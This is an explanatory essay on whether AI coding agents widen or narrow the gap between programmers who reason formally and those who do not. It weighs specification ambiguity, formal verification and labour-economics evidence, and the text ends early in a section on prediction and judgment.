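# AI-Assisted Programming and the Gap Between People Who Can and Cannot Reason Formally

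## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI-assisted programming means making software with the help of large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text and code from very large collections of both. A person describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and the model writes some or all of it. Much of this work is now done through coding agents, AI systems that follow a person's instructions to plan, write, run and correct code over many steps. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by the programming-tool company JetBrains, found that 90% used such agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use, 37% in April 2026, but its question covered all kinds of work and its respondents included students and researchers. In 2025, 14% of respondents to the same question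 reported daily use.

Some programmers and computer scientists conclude that as AI writes more code, only people who can reason precisely will keep a role in software work. They start from the view that typing code was never the hard part. Jason Gorman, a software development expert quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), says the hard part is "knowing exactly what to ask for".

### Three propositions

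The claim runs together three propositions, each of which could be true or false without the others:

1. People who reason formally get better results with AI tools than people who do not.
2. The difference shows in who has work and what it pays.
3. The difference lasts as the tools improve.

People who reason precisely could get better results with AI without earning more, for instance if employers cannot tell who they are. Pay could also diverge without any difference in results if employers who believe the claim favour mathematics graduates, whether or not those graduates do better work with AI. Even if precise reasoners get better results and higher pay, both advantages could disappear in a few years if AI systems learn to do the reasoning.

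Testing the first proposition also requires a baseline, because people who get better results with AI may have had the same advantage before it. To show that AI has widened a skill gap (the difference in output, employment or pay between workers with more and less of a given skill), a study has to compare the gap with and without the tools. The ideal dataset would include measurements of workers' reasoning from before AI tools arrived and records of their output, jobs and pay since then, but no such dataset exists yet. The available studies each cover part of the question, and many sort people by seniority or education, which are only loose proxies for reasoning ability.

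### From autocomplete to coding agents

What a person has to contribute depends on what the tool does, which has changed quickly. Early tools such as IntelliSense completed a single word or symbol from the file the programmer had open. Around 2018 TabNine, followed by GitHub Copilot, began to suggest whole functions. From late 2022 ChatGPT let anyone ask for code in plain language, and editors such as Cursor then gave the model a view of the entire project, so that it could change several files together. Later agents such as Devin and Claude Code run commands and tests and revise their own work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and sorts the ways of using such tools into six levels by what the human still approves. At the lowest level, the programmer approves every suggestion. At the middle levels, the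 programmer reviews each set of changes or each risky command. At the second-highest level, the human judges only the finished result, and at the highest, only the policies that govern the agent. The same product can work at several levels, depending on how much the user hands over.

Cursor's users have shifted from autocomplete to agents. According to Truell, in *The third era of AI software development*, Cursor had about two and a half autocomplete users for every agent user in March 2025, and two agent users for every autocomplete user about a year later. Truell, who writes for Cursor and so has a commercial interest in agents, describes the human's remaining job as defining the problem and setting the criteria for review. *Agentic Education* (2026), a paper on teaching people to use these tools, describes the same change as a move from driver to reviewer.

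Some users do not review the code at all. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting AI-generated code with little inspection or understanding. Many people, including Jha and colleagues, now use the term for almost any programming by conversation. The narrower sense, building software by instructing an AI and judging the result without reading the code, is the useful one for evaluating the claim.

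The models behind these agents are improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, adds that the progress is becoming harder to measure. One of METR's measures, the time horizon, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR's general account of its method, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes these tasks as self-contained and well specified, to be fair to both humans and models, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with an existing body of code. A person has therefore decided what the program should do before the timing starts, and the claim is about the skill of making that decision.

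### What formal reasoning is

Formal reasoning is working out exactly what follows from stated rules or conditions in every case they cover. Programmers need it for specification and for checking. A specification states, in ordinary language or a formal notation, what a program must do. Checking is finding out whether the program does what was wanted, by reading it, testing it or proving something about it.

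*How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a requirement that if the system detects an error, it shall show an error message. Readers can interpret this in two ways. As an implication, it specifies only what happens when there is an error, so a program that always showed the message would satisfy it. As an equivalence, it also requires that the message not appear when there is no error. A tester who reads the requirement as an implication may test only the error case and so miss a program that raises false alarms.

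Fischbach and colleagues gave 12 sentences of this kind to 104 people who write, implement or check software requirements for a living, and asked what follows when the "if" part does not occur. The respondents disagreed on whether the condition was merely sufficient for the result or also necessary. Nearly all were non-native speakers reading English, which may account for part of the confusion. But neither reading is simply a mistake, since people use "if" both ways. Formal reasoning helps a reader notice that the sentence permits both and ask which one the customer meant.

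Psychologists test the same skill with abstract rules. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, summarise what people conclude from "if p then q". When told that p is true, practically everyone infers q. When told that q is false, only about 60% infer that p is false, which does follow. About 75% infer p from q, and about 55% infer "not q" from "not p", though neither follows on the logician's reading of "if". People make the last of these inferences when they go from "an error brings a message" to "no error, no message".

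Four other things often pass for formal reasoning, and evidence about any of them is at best indirect evidence about the claim.

In *Prompting Is Programming* (2026), the software engineer Aaron Brethorst describes watching a friend, an Ivy League professor in the liberal arts, go in circles with the AI model Claude without ever stating a goal. Brethorst thinks the friend lacked a set of habits: saying what "done" looks like, cutting the work into pieces small enough to check, and asking which of one's own instructions caused a bad answer. None of these requires a programming language, and Brethorst finds them in finance staff who build elaborate spreadsheets. But Brethorst thinks people mostly acquire them through years of correction by a compiler, the program that translates code for the machine and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. If so, people who have the habits will usually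 know a programming language too. This is one anecdote and a theory built on it, but it shows how someone can have the habits without knowing a programming language.

Researchers often measure years of experience instead of reasoning because years are easier to count. More than half the people in the survey by Fischbach and colleagues had at least four years in requirements work or a related field. Experience had some bearing on how they read the sentences, but these working professionals did not agree on one reading.

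Domain expertise is knowledge of the problem the software serves, such as accounting rules or an existing codebase. It matters a great deal, but it is different from the ability to reason formally. Fischbach and colleagues took some of their sentences from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door, whose behaviour everyone could be expected to know, and others from aerospace documents that few respondents would find familiar. Familiarity with the domain did not bring agreement. It is also possible to reason well enough from incomplete facts. The engineer Sean Goedecke, in *You have to beat the models at something* (2026), reports that coding agents now rarely make simple logical slips such as counting one step too many. He attributes their errors to missing knowledge, as when an agent rebuilds something that already exists elsewhere in the codebase.

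General intelligence is the hardest of the four to separate from formal reasoning. Attridge and Inglis gave English school pupils of about sixteen a set of "if p then q" problems and a short pattern-completion test of the kind found in intelligence tests. The scores correlated at 0.417, which means that the tests share about a sixth of their variation (0.417² ≈ 0.17). The true overlap is probably larger, because short tests are noisy and noise lowers correlations. But an earlier study that Attridge and Inglis cite suggests that the two abilities do differ, since mathematics undergraduates did better on such problems than other undergraduates of matched intelligence. Temperament, or the kind of student who chooses mathematics, might explain that result as well as training does. The distinction matters because if formal reasoning were just general intelligence, the claim would reduce to the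 older and less surprising idea that clever people do well in demanding jobs.

### Complements, substitutes and two developers

Economists call a tool a substitute for a skill when it does what the skill did and so makes the skill less valuable, and a complement when it makes the skill more valuable. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives the self-checkout machine, which replaces cashiers, as an example of a substitute, and the autopilot, which works alongside pilots, as an example of a complement. It also explains how one tool can be both. A job consists of several tasks. Within a single task, a firm uses whichever is cheaper, the worker or the machine. But one task can't replace another, because they all have to be done. A car with a welded chassis still needs brakes. A machine that takes over one task therefore makes the remaining tasks, and the people who are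 good at them, more valuable.

Suppose developers A and B each need 6 hours to write a program, but A needs another 4 hours to specify and check it and B needs another 8. Their totals are 10 and 14 hours, so B takes 1.4 times as long as A. If AI does the writing, only the 4 and 8 hours remain, and B takes twice as long. Suppose instead that both need 4 hours to specify and check the program, but A writes it in 6 hours and B in 12. Their totals are 10 and 16 hours. If AI does the writing, both need 4 hours and the gap closes.

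| What the developers differ in | A's hours | B's hours | B's hours divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying and checking, before AI | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 1.4 |
| Specifying and checking, once AI writes | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Writing, before AI | 6 + 4 = 10 | 12 + 4 = 16 | 1.6 |
| Writing, once AI writes | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In general, the ratio of B's total time to A's before AI is a weighted average of two ratios, one for writing and one for specifying and checking, and the weights are the shares of A's time that each takes. When the developers differ only in specifying and checking, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. If AI writes the code, only the second ratio remains, so the relative gap widens exactly when people differ more in specifying and checking than in writing. The difference between A and B stays at 4 hours per program, but the difference in output grows. Over a 40-hour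 week, A goes from 4 programs to 10, and B from just under 3 to 5, if there is demand for that many programs.

The example generously assumes that AI writes code without taking any human time and that the hours for specifying and checking stay the same. In practice, people may take longer to check code they did not write, or less time if the agent tests its own work thoroughly. The example also doesn't explain why B needs 8 hours. B may be slow at working out which cases the specification has to cover, or may not know the accounting rules the program must follow. Only the first explanation supports the claim about formal reasoning.

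Something like this pattern appears in earlier waves of automation. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, measured how the expertise that occupations demand changed over four decades as they lost some tasks and gained new ones. Where automation removed the inexpert tasks, wages rose and employment fell. Where it removed the expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose, because less expert workers could now enter. This leaves open whether writing code was the expert part of a software job. Agrawal and colleagues place the scarce skill elsewhere. In their 2025 model, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises, AI substitutes for skill in carrying out an improvement and complements the judgment of where an improvement is possible. Autor and Thompson's result also means that a test of the second proposition has to look at both pay and employment, since higher pay for the developers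 who remain could go together with fewer jobs.

If AI also specifies and checks the program, no human hours are left for comparing developers' speed.

The disagreement about AI and programming skill is largely about which of these situations is real. Some people think precise reasoning will decide who keeps a role, because they believe developers differ mainly in specifying and checking, and that AI will leave those tasks to people. Others expect AI to narrow skill gaps because they believe the larger differences were in writing code. People who put domain expertise first can accept that B needs 8 hours, but they think the cause is what B doesn't know about the problem. Those who expect AI to take over the reasoning too think A's advantage is temporary, whatever its source.

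## The case that precise reasoning decides who keeps a role

Jason Gorman, who has taught software teams for over 25 years, says the hard part of programming is knowing what to ask for, which means turning human thinking, with its ambiguities and contradictions, into something "logically precise and unambiguous". Better tools for expressing a thought don't make the thought more exact, and in a passage Willison quotes, Gorman says the difficulty was as real with punched cards, COBOL and Visual Basic as it is with prompts.

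In SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026), Gorman says that models produce code far faster than people can test or understand it, so testing and understanding set the pace of the whole job. He also assumes that each request to a model has perhaps an 80% chance of coming out right. If a developer asks for 20 features, each building on the one before, and leaves the model to work unattended, the chance that all 20 come out right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

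A test that catches every failure improves those odds, because the agent can try again. With three tries per feature, the chance of getting one feature right is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and the chance of getting all 20 right is about 85%. Real tries are not independent, and Gorman describes agents going round in circles on problems that no number of tries will solve. But the benefit of retrying explains why Gorman wants the agent to have each goal as a test before it writes any code. In Gorman's own experiments, agents with a test to satisfy finished much more often, though never every time. The same arithmetic weakens Gorman's claim that long unattended runs are a fantasy. Good tests make them plausible, and METR has measured rapid growth in the length of the tasks that models complete. But a test still catches failures only if its author knew what would count as one.

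Leslie Lamport won the 2013 Turing Award for work on systems of cooperating computers. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Write Software With Mathematical Perfection*, he says that very few programmers think in terms of algorithms, and that universities should teach them to think and write before they code. The mathematics they need is simple, and they have probably taken a course in it, passed the exam and forgotten it. His 2024 Stanford lecture, *Programming ≠ Coding*, made the same case and described coding as the last step in writing a program.

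Lamport's conviction came partly from a mistake. In developing.dev's *Turing Award Winner On Thinking Clearly, Paxos vs Raft, Working with Dijkstra*, Lamport recalls reading in 1972 a complicated solution to the problem of keeping two programs from using a shared resource, such as a printer, at the same time. Lamport thought the problem shouldn't be so hard and sent the journal a very simple algorithm. A couple of weeks later the editor wrote back, pointing out a bug. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so anyone who imagines a few typical runs will miss most of them. Lamport's usual method is to look for an invariant, a condition that holds at every moment of every run. Whoever finds the right one only has to show that it holds at the start and that no step breaks it.

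The printer problem came from Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist who also made the classic case against programming in ordinary language. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he answered people who hoped that machines able to follow instructions in our native tongues would make life easier. He argued that changing an interface can add work for both person and machine, rather than just dividing a fixed amount differently, because communicating across the interface is itself work. Formal symbols have a few simple rules for which steps are legitimate, and those rules exclude nonsense that ordinary language allows. Dijkstra wrote that ordinary language feels natural because it is easy to use for "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

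Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as hard to make as to use. Such machines now exist, but that doesn't settle how well people can tell them what they want. Dijkstra didn't think only a gifted few could be precise, because he believed formal symbols let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. He and Lamport complain that few people have learned to reason this way, not that few are able to.

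### A discount rule with two meanings

Suppose a shopkeeper gives a programmer or a coding agent this rule: "Members or customers over 65 with an order above £100 get 10% off." The rule has two natural readings.

- Strict: (member or over 65) and order above £100. Everyone needs a large order.
- Generous: member or (over 65 and order above £100). Members get the discount on any order.

Three yes-or-no conditions make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of customer.

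| Member | Over 65 | Order above £100 | Strict rule | Generous rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 10% off | 10% off |
| yes | no | yes | 10% off | 10% off |
| no | yes | yes | 10% off | 10% off |
| no | no | yes | full price | full price |
| yes | yes | no | **full price** | **10% off** |
| yes | no | no | **full price** | **10% off** |
| no | yes | no | full price | full price |
| no | no | no | full price | full price |

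The rules give different results in two of the eight rows. A 40-year-old member with a £50 order pays £50 under the strict rule and £45 under the generous one. If the shopkeeper meant the strict rule and takes a thousand such orders a week, the generous one costs the shop £5,000 a week.

A program can end up with one of the rules without anyone having chosen it. Most programming languages group "and" before "or", so a programmer who types the conditions in the order the shopkeeper spoke them gets the generous rule. Testing may not reveal this. If a tester tries a member, a customer over 65, a member over 65 and someone who is neither, each with a £150 order, every test passes whichever rule the shopkeeper meant, because the rules differ only when a member places a small order.

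Someone used to reasoning about conditions can find that case without the table. The generous rule covers everyone the strict rule does, plus all members with orders of £100 or less. The only question left for the shopkeeper is whether members get the discount on small orders. The shopkeeper can answer that immediately, without any notation, if somebody thinks to ask.

Showing the shopkeeper the rule again would probably not help. In an earlier note on programming languages that imitate ordinary notation, Dijkstra described a checker who understands the problem but not programming. Familiar words mislead such a person, who will probably approve the text after recognising the problem in it. The shopkeeper would recognise the discount rule in the same way.

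Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a formal specification, but someone still has to choose between the rules. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification common. It has been rare so far because it takes so much work. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models are getting good at writing proofs, and a proof assistant rejects any invalid one, so a model's mistakes there do little harm. Kleppmann concludes that the hard part will become writing the specification and making sure the proven properties are the ones people cared about. The shop's program could be proven to follow the generous rule when the shopkeeper wanted the strict one.

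Kleppmann's forecast is milder than Gorman's. Writing the proofs for formal verification takes PhD-level training, and Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world can do it. Writing a specification still takes expertise and careful thought, but it is far quicker and easier. If AI writes the proofs, more people should therefore be able to do formal verification.

### From cheap code to scarce skill

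Having AI write code does not by itself make people who specify and check well scarce, although the economic step of the argument depends on their becoming scarce. A firm that orders 100 programs like developer A's, each taking 6 hours to write and 4 to specify and check, needs 400 hours of specifying and checking both before and after AI takes over the writing. The 600 hours of writing disappear, and the people who did that work can now compete for the remaining 400.

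Two things could make skill at specifying and checking code scarce. Firms might order many more programs, and in this example they would need 250 instead of 100 to keep everyone as busy as before. Or many of the people who used to write code might turn out to be poor at specifying and checking it, and Lamport's complaint about programmers and mathematics is a reason to expect this. If he is wrong, the displaced code writers can take up specifying, and the pay for it could even fall.

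In *The Hottest AI Coding Skill In 2026?* (2026), Gorman predicts, "only half-joking", that the developers in highest demand will be those who don't need AI. Outages have become common, and managers want someone who can repair a critical system at two in the morning when the AI fails. Gorman teaches the practices this prediction favours, and so has an interest in it. Working without AI also takes more than formal reasoning. In the interview with SE Radio, Gorman says that knowing the tools is a small part of what a developer needs to know, which also includes knowledge of the business, such as banking or retail. Any premium employers pay for such people would therefore be partly for experience and domain expertise.

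### Where the argument is weakest

The shopkeeper's question needed no notation, and people without formal training ask questions like it every day. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, bases a reply to Dijkstra on this point in *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (2025). Brooker points out that almost all programs have always begun as requests in ordinary language. Customers ask for something vague. Engineers fill in what they can from common sense and similar projects, then ask about the rest, such as whether the daily average should be the mean or the median. People build software through such conversations, and language models let them have those conversations with a computer.

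Brooker concedes Dijkstra's point about ambiguity, and gives an example that supports Dijkstra's side. Many implementations of Paxos, Lamport's algorithm for getting several computers to agree, share a bug that comes from an ambiguity in a prose description of the algorithm. Lamport would conclude that prose is the wrong medium for algorithms. A conversation can settle an ambiguity only after somebody notices it, and many competent engineers did not notice this one.

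AI may also shorten the formal training itself. Huang (2025), in *The AI Revolution in TLA+ Modeling*, reports that an engineer on Microsoft's Azure Storage team used AI tools to write a first production specification in TLA+, Lamport's specification language, in five hours, after only watching Lamport's training videos. Huang's own first specification had taken a month. This is a single case, reported by an enthusiast. At a two-day TLA+ workshop at the database company MongoDB, only one or two people got as far as modelling a system. The organisers ran it again with AI two years later, in May 2026. According to Metadata's *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* (2026), AI makes formal methods both more necessary and easier.

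Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches formal methods, is less encouraged by what beginners produce. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026), he examines a specification that a model appears to have written for software that shares security data. The specification permits an import if the policy accepts unsigned files or the file has a signature, then checks that an import is not permitted when neither condition holds. The check repeats the definition, so it cannot fail. The equivalent in the shop example would be to define the discount by the generous rule and then confirm that members get it. The file also did not compile, so whoever published it had never run it.

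Wayne can usually get more interesting properties from a model than clients can, which suggests that skill still matters, though how much is unclear. AI might cut the practice a person needs from 80 hours to 20, or only to 75. Wayne wrote the post in March 2026 and thought all of it might be out of date by June.

People may be able to learn some habits of formal reasoning without the notation. Wayne's talk *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist* (2026) sets out to teach people, in about forty minutes, to look separately at a system's specification, the environment it assumes, and the properties it should and shouldn't have. Those who think reasoning decides who keeps a role can accept this, since their claim is about reasoning, not diplomas. But it would make precise reasoning easier to learn, so whether someone can already do it would be a weaker basis for predicting whether they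 will lose work.

A more serious difficulty is that a current model may find the ambiguity in the discount rule by itself, list both readings and ask which one the shopkeeper meant. Brooker describes a system built by colleagues that does something similar for written policies. It turns the policy into formal rules, restates them for the customer to review, looks for contradictions and asks the customer to resolve them. It also generates test cases for people to check. Any shopkeeper can judge a test case such as "A 40-year-old member with a £50 order pays £45. Is that right?", and so gets the benefit of formal reasoning without having to do it.

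In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the blog Haskell for all, argues that people can move the labour of being precise from code into a document but cannot escape it. Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that directs coding agents. OpenAI invites people to have an agent rebuild it from a written specification, much of which reads like code, with database fields, formulas for retry delays and whole algorithms in outline. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from this specification in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them it still made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

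This was one trial in Haskell, a less common language, with a model from early 2026. Gonzalez replies that agents which struggle with Haskell cannot generalise reliably beyond their training data. But the example also supports the opposite view, because the Symphony specification was a sixth of the length of OpenAI's own version of the program. That would be a large saving once agents could build from it reliably.

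Gonzalez adds that agents "are not mind readers" and can do little for someone whose own thoughts are confused. Human programmers have the same limit, but they get around it by asking questions. Brooker's position is harder to defend when nobody asks. Brooker concedes that it may not be obvious when an answer is wrong and the conversation needs another round. The programmer Benjamin Congdon finds that models now turn English descriptions into crisp tests, but a model that has adopted the generous rule without flagging it will write both its code and its tests from the same misreading, and the tests will pass. A model that does list possible readings can also leave some out. "Over 65" might apply to the members too, in which case a 40-year-old member gets no discount even on a £150 order, and a model that offered only the strict and generous rules would have missed this. A better model would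 offer all three, so this reply holds only while people notice gaps that models miss.

Not every gap in a request needs filling. Syme (2025) argues in *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* that ambiguity is often useful generality, and that the skill often lies in specifying less. The shopkeeper doesn't care how the program stores a customer's age, and specifying it would only restrict the programmer. But someone still has to recognize which gaps matter, and the missing detail in the discount rule didn't look like a gap.

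Finally, much software tolerates error. Lamport agrees in his interview with Quanta Magazine that most code doesn't need a very precise statement of what it should do. Brooker thinks the results of most programs don't matter all that much. Wayne says in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that software which is 90%, 95% or 99% correct will usually do, and that a firm may be better off making it pleasant to use than fixing the last 1%. At the rate of the seL4 proof, verifying a shop program of 10,000 lines would take about 5,000 person-days, which is more work than getting a discount rule right is worth.

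Kleppmann answers that verification will soon take much less work. At a hundredth of the seL4 rate, the same program would take 50 person-days, and firms would verify software they now leave unverified. Kleppmann also suspects that people tolerate bugs partly because users, not developers, bear the consequences. In *Coding Is When We're Least Productive* (2026), Gorman asks how many sweets in a bowl you would check before giving them to your children if 1% contained broken glass. You would check them all, because you wouldn't know which ones had glass in them. The analogy fits software that can injure people or lose their data, but not a shop that undercharges one customer in a hundred by £5, because the shop can correct the mistake later.

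Programmers trust a compiler's output without reading it, but Gorman calls comparing AI models to compilers a category mistake. There is good reason to treat them differently, since a compiler translates a program that has one meaning, while a model may start from an ambiguous sentence. Kleppmann thinks programmers could trust AI-written code in the same way if it were proved to meet a specification, which somebody would first have to write.

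Where errors have serious consequences, writing the specification takes a lot of work. Wayne's example is the requirement "all messages are logged", which leaves open whether it covers all messages sent or only those that arrive, whether the system may log a message twice or lose it after logging it, and what should happen if the server fails halfway through. Lamport puts computer chips and cloud infrastructure in this class, and Brooker expects engineers to go back to formal notation for security, legal compliance and anything that other systems depend on.

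On this evidence, the view is most convincing for software of that kind. Lamport and Brooker both think most programs fall outside it, though neither gives a count. But such software may account for a larger share of jobs than of programs, since firms presumably pay professionals mainly to work on the software whose failures would cost them most. Gorman's engineer, for example, is repairing a critical system at two in the morning.

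## Two rival views: AI narrows skill gaps, or knowledge of the problem matters more than logic

Gorman's engineer is valuable because few people can repair a critical system at two in the morning. But a model that had learned from the records of thousands of such repairs might guide a less experienced colleague through the same kind of repair. If AI spreads skill this way, it will narrow skill gaps, including the lead of people who reason precisely. Other critics accept that some skill will stay scarce but think it will be domain expertise, meaning knowledge of what is worth building and whether the result is right.

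### Passing on what the best workers know

Much of the early evidence for the view that AI narrows skill gaps came from customer support. In autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT, a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small firms began giving its support staff a tool based on GPT-3, an early large language model. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) covers 5,172 of the company's support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered customers' technical questions by text chat.

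The tool's makers trained it on past chats labelled by outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the worker could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Nobody had to write down what the best workers did. Many of them probably couldn't have explained how they knew when to ask one more question, but the model could learn such habits from examples and offer them to everyone.

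Because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the budget was limited, members of the same team got the tool at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare each worker's change in output with that of workers who did not have it yet. On average, the tool raised problems solved per hour by 15%, from about 2 to 2.3. The weakest fifth of workers improved by 36%. The strongest fifth showed no significant gain, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool. Managers chose who went first and may have favoured stronger workers, but an estimate based on when each team first got access showed a gain at least as large.

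The researchers also found signs that the workers were learning. Weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones. When the tool broke down, workers who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before using it, while those who had mostly ignored it showed no such gain. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

This complicates the claim about formal reasoning, because one habit that sets the best support workers apart is asking more questions before they offer a solution, so they don't waste time on the wrong problem. The shopkeeper with the ambiguous discount rule needed someone to ask those questions. If a model can prompt a novice to ask the right question, the novice may not need to work out why it is the right one.

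But customer support suits this kind of tool unusually well. Sixteen topics accounted for more than 90% of the chats, and the company had a record of which answers had worked. The tool made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. A programmer could not have learned from any archive which discount rule the shopkeeper meant, though records of similar projects might have shown that the question was worth asking. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had no data on wages or hiring. A firm whose novices improve might hire more of them or replace them with a better model.

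Later experiments, including some with programmers, support the view that AI narrows skill gaps, but mainly for simple work. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, novices tended to gain more from AI on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks was mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks. The reviewers counted a task as complex if it scored high on at least three of four features: how much knowledge it needs, how unclear the goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much context it requires. When the goal is clear, someone else has usually specified it. An experiment that gives everyone the same clear instructions can therefore show that AI closes the gap in writing code, but not much about the gap in deciding what the code should do. Some of the novices' gains may also come from handing in the AI's answer unchanged, which doesn't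 narrow the gap in their own skill.

### Expert work for more people

David Autor, an MIT labour economist who co-wrote *Expertise*, made a broader argument in his 2024 essay *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. People once expected computers to flatten hierarchies by giving everyone access to information. According to the working-paper version, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, the opposite happened, because information is only an input to decisions, which elite experts make. Autor argues that AI can combine information and rules with acquired experience, so it could help more people make those decisions. His examples are medical care, legal documents, university teaching and software. He calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

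In Autor's argument, the people who could take on expert work are those with "complementary knowledge", such as nurse practitioners, who already examine patients and might use AI to make diagnoses that only doctors make now. The software equivalent would be a bookkeeper who knows what an invoicing program has to do. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect AI to narrow the gap between professional programmers and people who know the problem, but much less reason to expect this for everybody else.

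*Liberating Logic in the Age of AI* (Schmidt and Runfola, 2025) goes further, concluding that computational thinking is "no longer scarce, it's everywhere". Computational thinking is the ability to turn a problem into a form that a computer can solve. It involves logic, abstraction and breaking problems into parts, so it overlaps heavily with formal reasoning. Until recently, people had to learn a programming language to make use of it, but a biologist or sociologist can now ask a model for a data analysis without writing any code. Schmidt and Runfola, computing academics at William & Mary in Virginia, compare this change with driving, which once required knowing how to build a car, later how to maintain one, and now little more than how to steer. In a separate article, *The Coming Commoditization of Computational Thinking*, Schmidt calls computational thinking a utility, something people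 can draw on like electricity.

The product of computational thinking has become common, though. A biologist can get an analysis from a model without being able to judge whether it is valid. Schmidt and Runfola accept this. They want students to test AI output and check unusual cases, and they write that chatbots are no substitute for domain knowledge and logical reasoning. They also expect the ability to frame problems to set new data scientists apart, which it could not do if everybody had it. Read consistently, they argue that AI makes programming languages less of a barrier, but that people still differ in how well they reason about what they ask for and what they get. This is compatible with the claim about formal reasoning.

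Their estimates of how developers spend time fit this reading too. Before AI, coding, testing and debugging took up to 70% of a developer's time and understanding the problem took the other 30%. Now manual coding takes about 20%, directing and overseeing AI takes about 50%, and understanding the problem still takes 30%. These figures combine several studies and are rough. If they are right, developers have spent most of the time AI freed on supervising it.

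### Which part of the job disappears

People who put domain expertise first can find economic support in the model behind Autor and Thompson's finding that automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others. The model mainly assumes that anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, but not the reverse, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks machines have not taken over. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can do the job.

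Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. In 1980, inventory clerks were paid more than accounting clerks. Much of the work that computers took from accounting clerks was the easy part of the job, and the problem-solving that remained needed training. Between 1980 and 2018 their hourly pay rose by 39% after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the hard part of their job, the routine calculations and record-keeping, and were left mostly with counting and stocking. Their pay fell by 13% and their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

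The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a programmer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on routine coding, 12 on difficult debugging (finding out why a program fails when the cause isn't obvious) and 12 on work anybody could do. Suppose also that of 100 job-seekers, 60 can do the routine coding, and 15 of those 60 can also do the debugging.

| What AI takes over | Job-seekers able to do the rest | Output per worker | Likely effect on programmers' pay |
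|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 1 | none |
| Routine coding | 15 | 40 ÷ 24 ≈ 1.7 | rises |
| Difficult debugging | 60 | 40 ÷ 28 ≈ 1.4 | falls |
| Both | 100 | 40 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.3 | falls towards the pay for work anybody can do |

If AI does the routine coding, each of the 15 programmers produces more and nobody new can compete for their jobs, so their pay should rise as long as customers want the extra programs. If AI does the debugging, the programmers also produce more, but four times as many people can now compete for their jobs, so their pay should fall.

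In real occupations, unlike in the model, some employees do little except the easy part. These employees lose out when AI takes it over, which would help explain why the number of accounting clerks fell.

Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the idea to software in *Beyond Job Displacement*. AI takes over senior engineers' easier tasks, such as boilerplate code and routine debugging, so their pay will probably rise. Basic programming is the expert part of a junior engineer's work, and AI does it faster and more cheaply, so they expect entry-level pay to fall. They also think more people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills may enter the field. People who put domain expertise first have this last group in mind.

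The forecast for senior engineers depends on AI automating only routine debugging. If coding agents also learn to do difficult debugging, senior engineers will be in the same position as the inventory clerks, and programmers' pay could rise first and fall later. Autor and Thompson describe the opposite sequence in Amazon's warehouses, where software first took over the thinking and robots are now taking over the physical work, which could make the remaining jobs more skilled and better paid.

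Two limits of the model matter here. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because each clerk got more done and firms didn't need much more accounting. The model also ranks all expertise on a single scale for simplicity, so it can't rank an accountant who knows the invoicing rules but can't debug against a programmer who can debug but doesn't know the rules. If AI takes over the coding and all the debugging, the model implies that anybody can do the job, but the job would still need someone who knows the invoicing rules, such as the accountant.

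### Prediction and judgment

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide decisions into prediction (estimating how likely various outcomes are) and judgment (deciding how much each outcome matters). In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), they argue that AI narrows gaps where workers differ mainly in prediction and widens them where workers differ mainly in judgment. Their example of narrowing is the customer-support study, where the best workers were better at predicting which reply would solve the problem, and the tool could predict that as well as they could.

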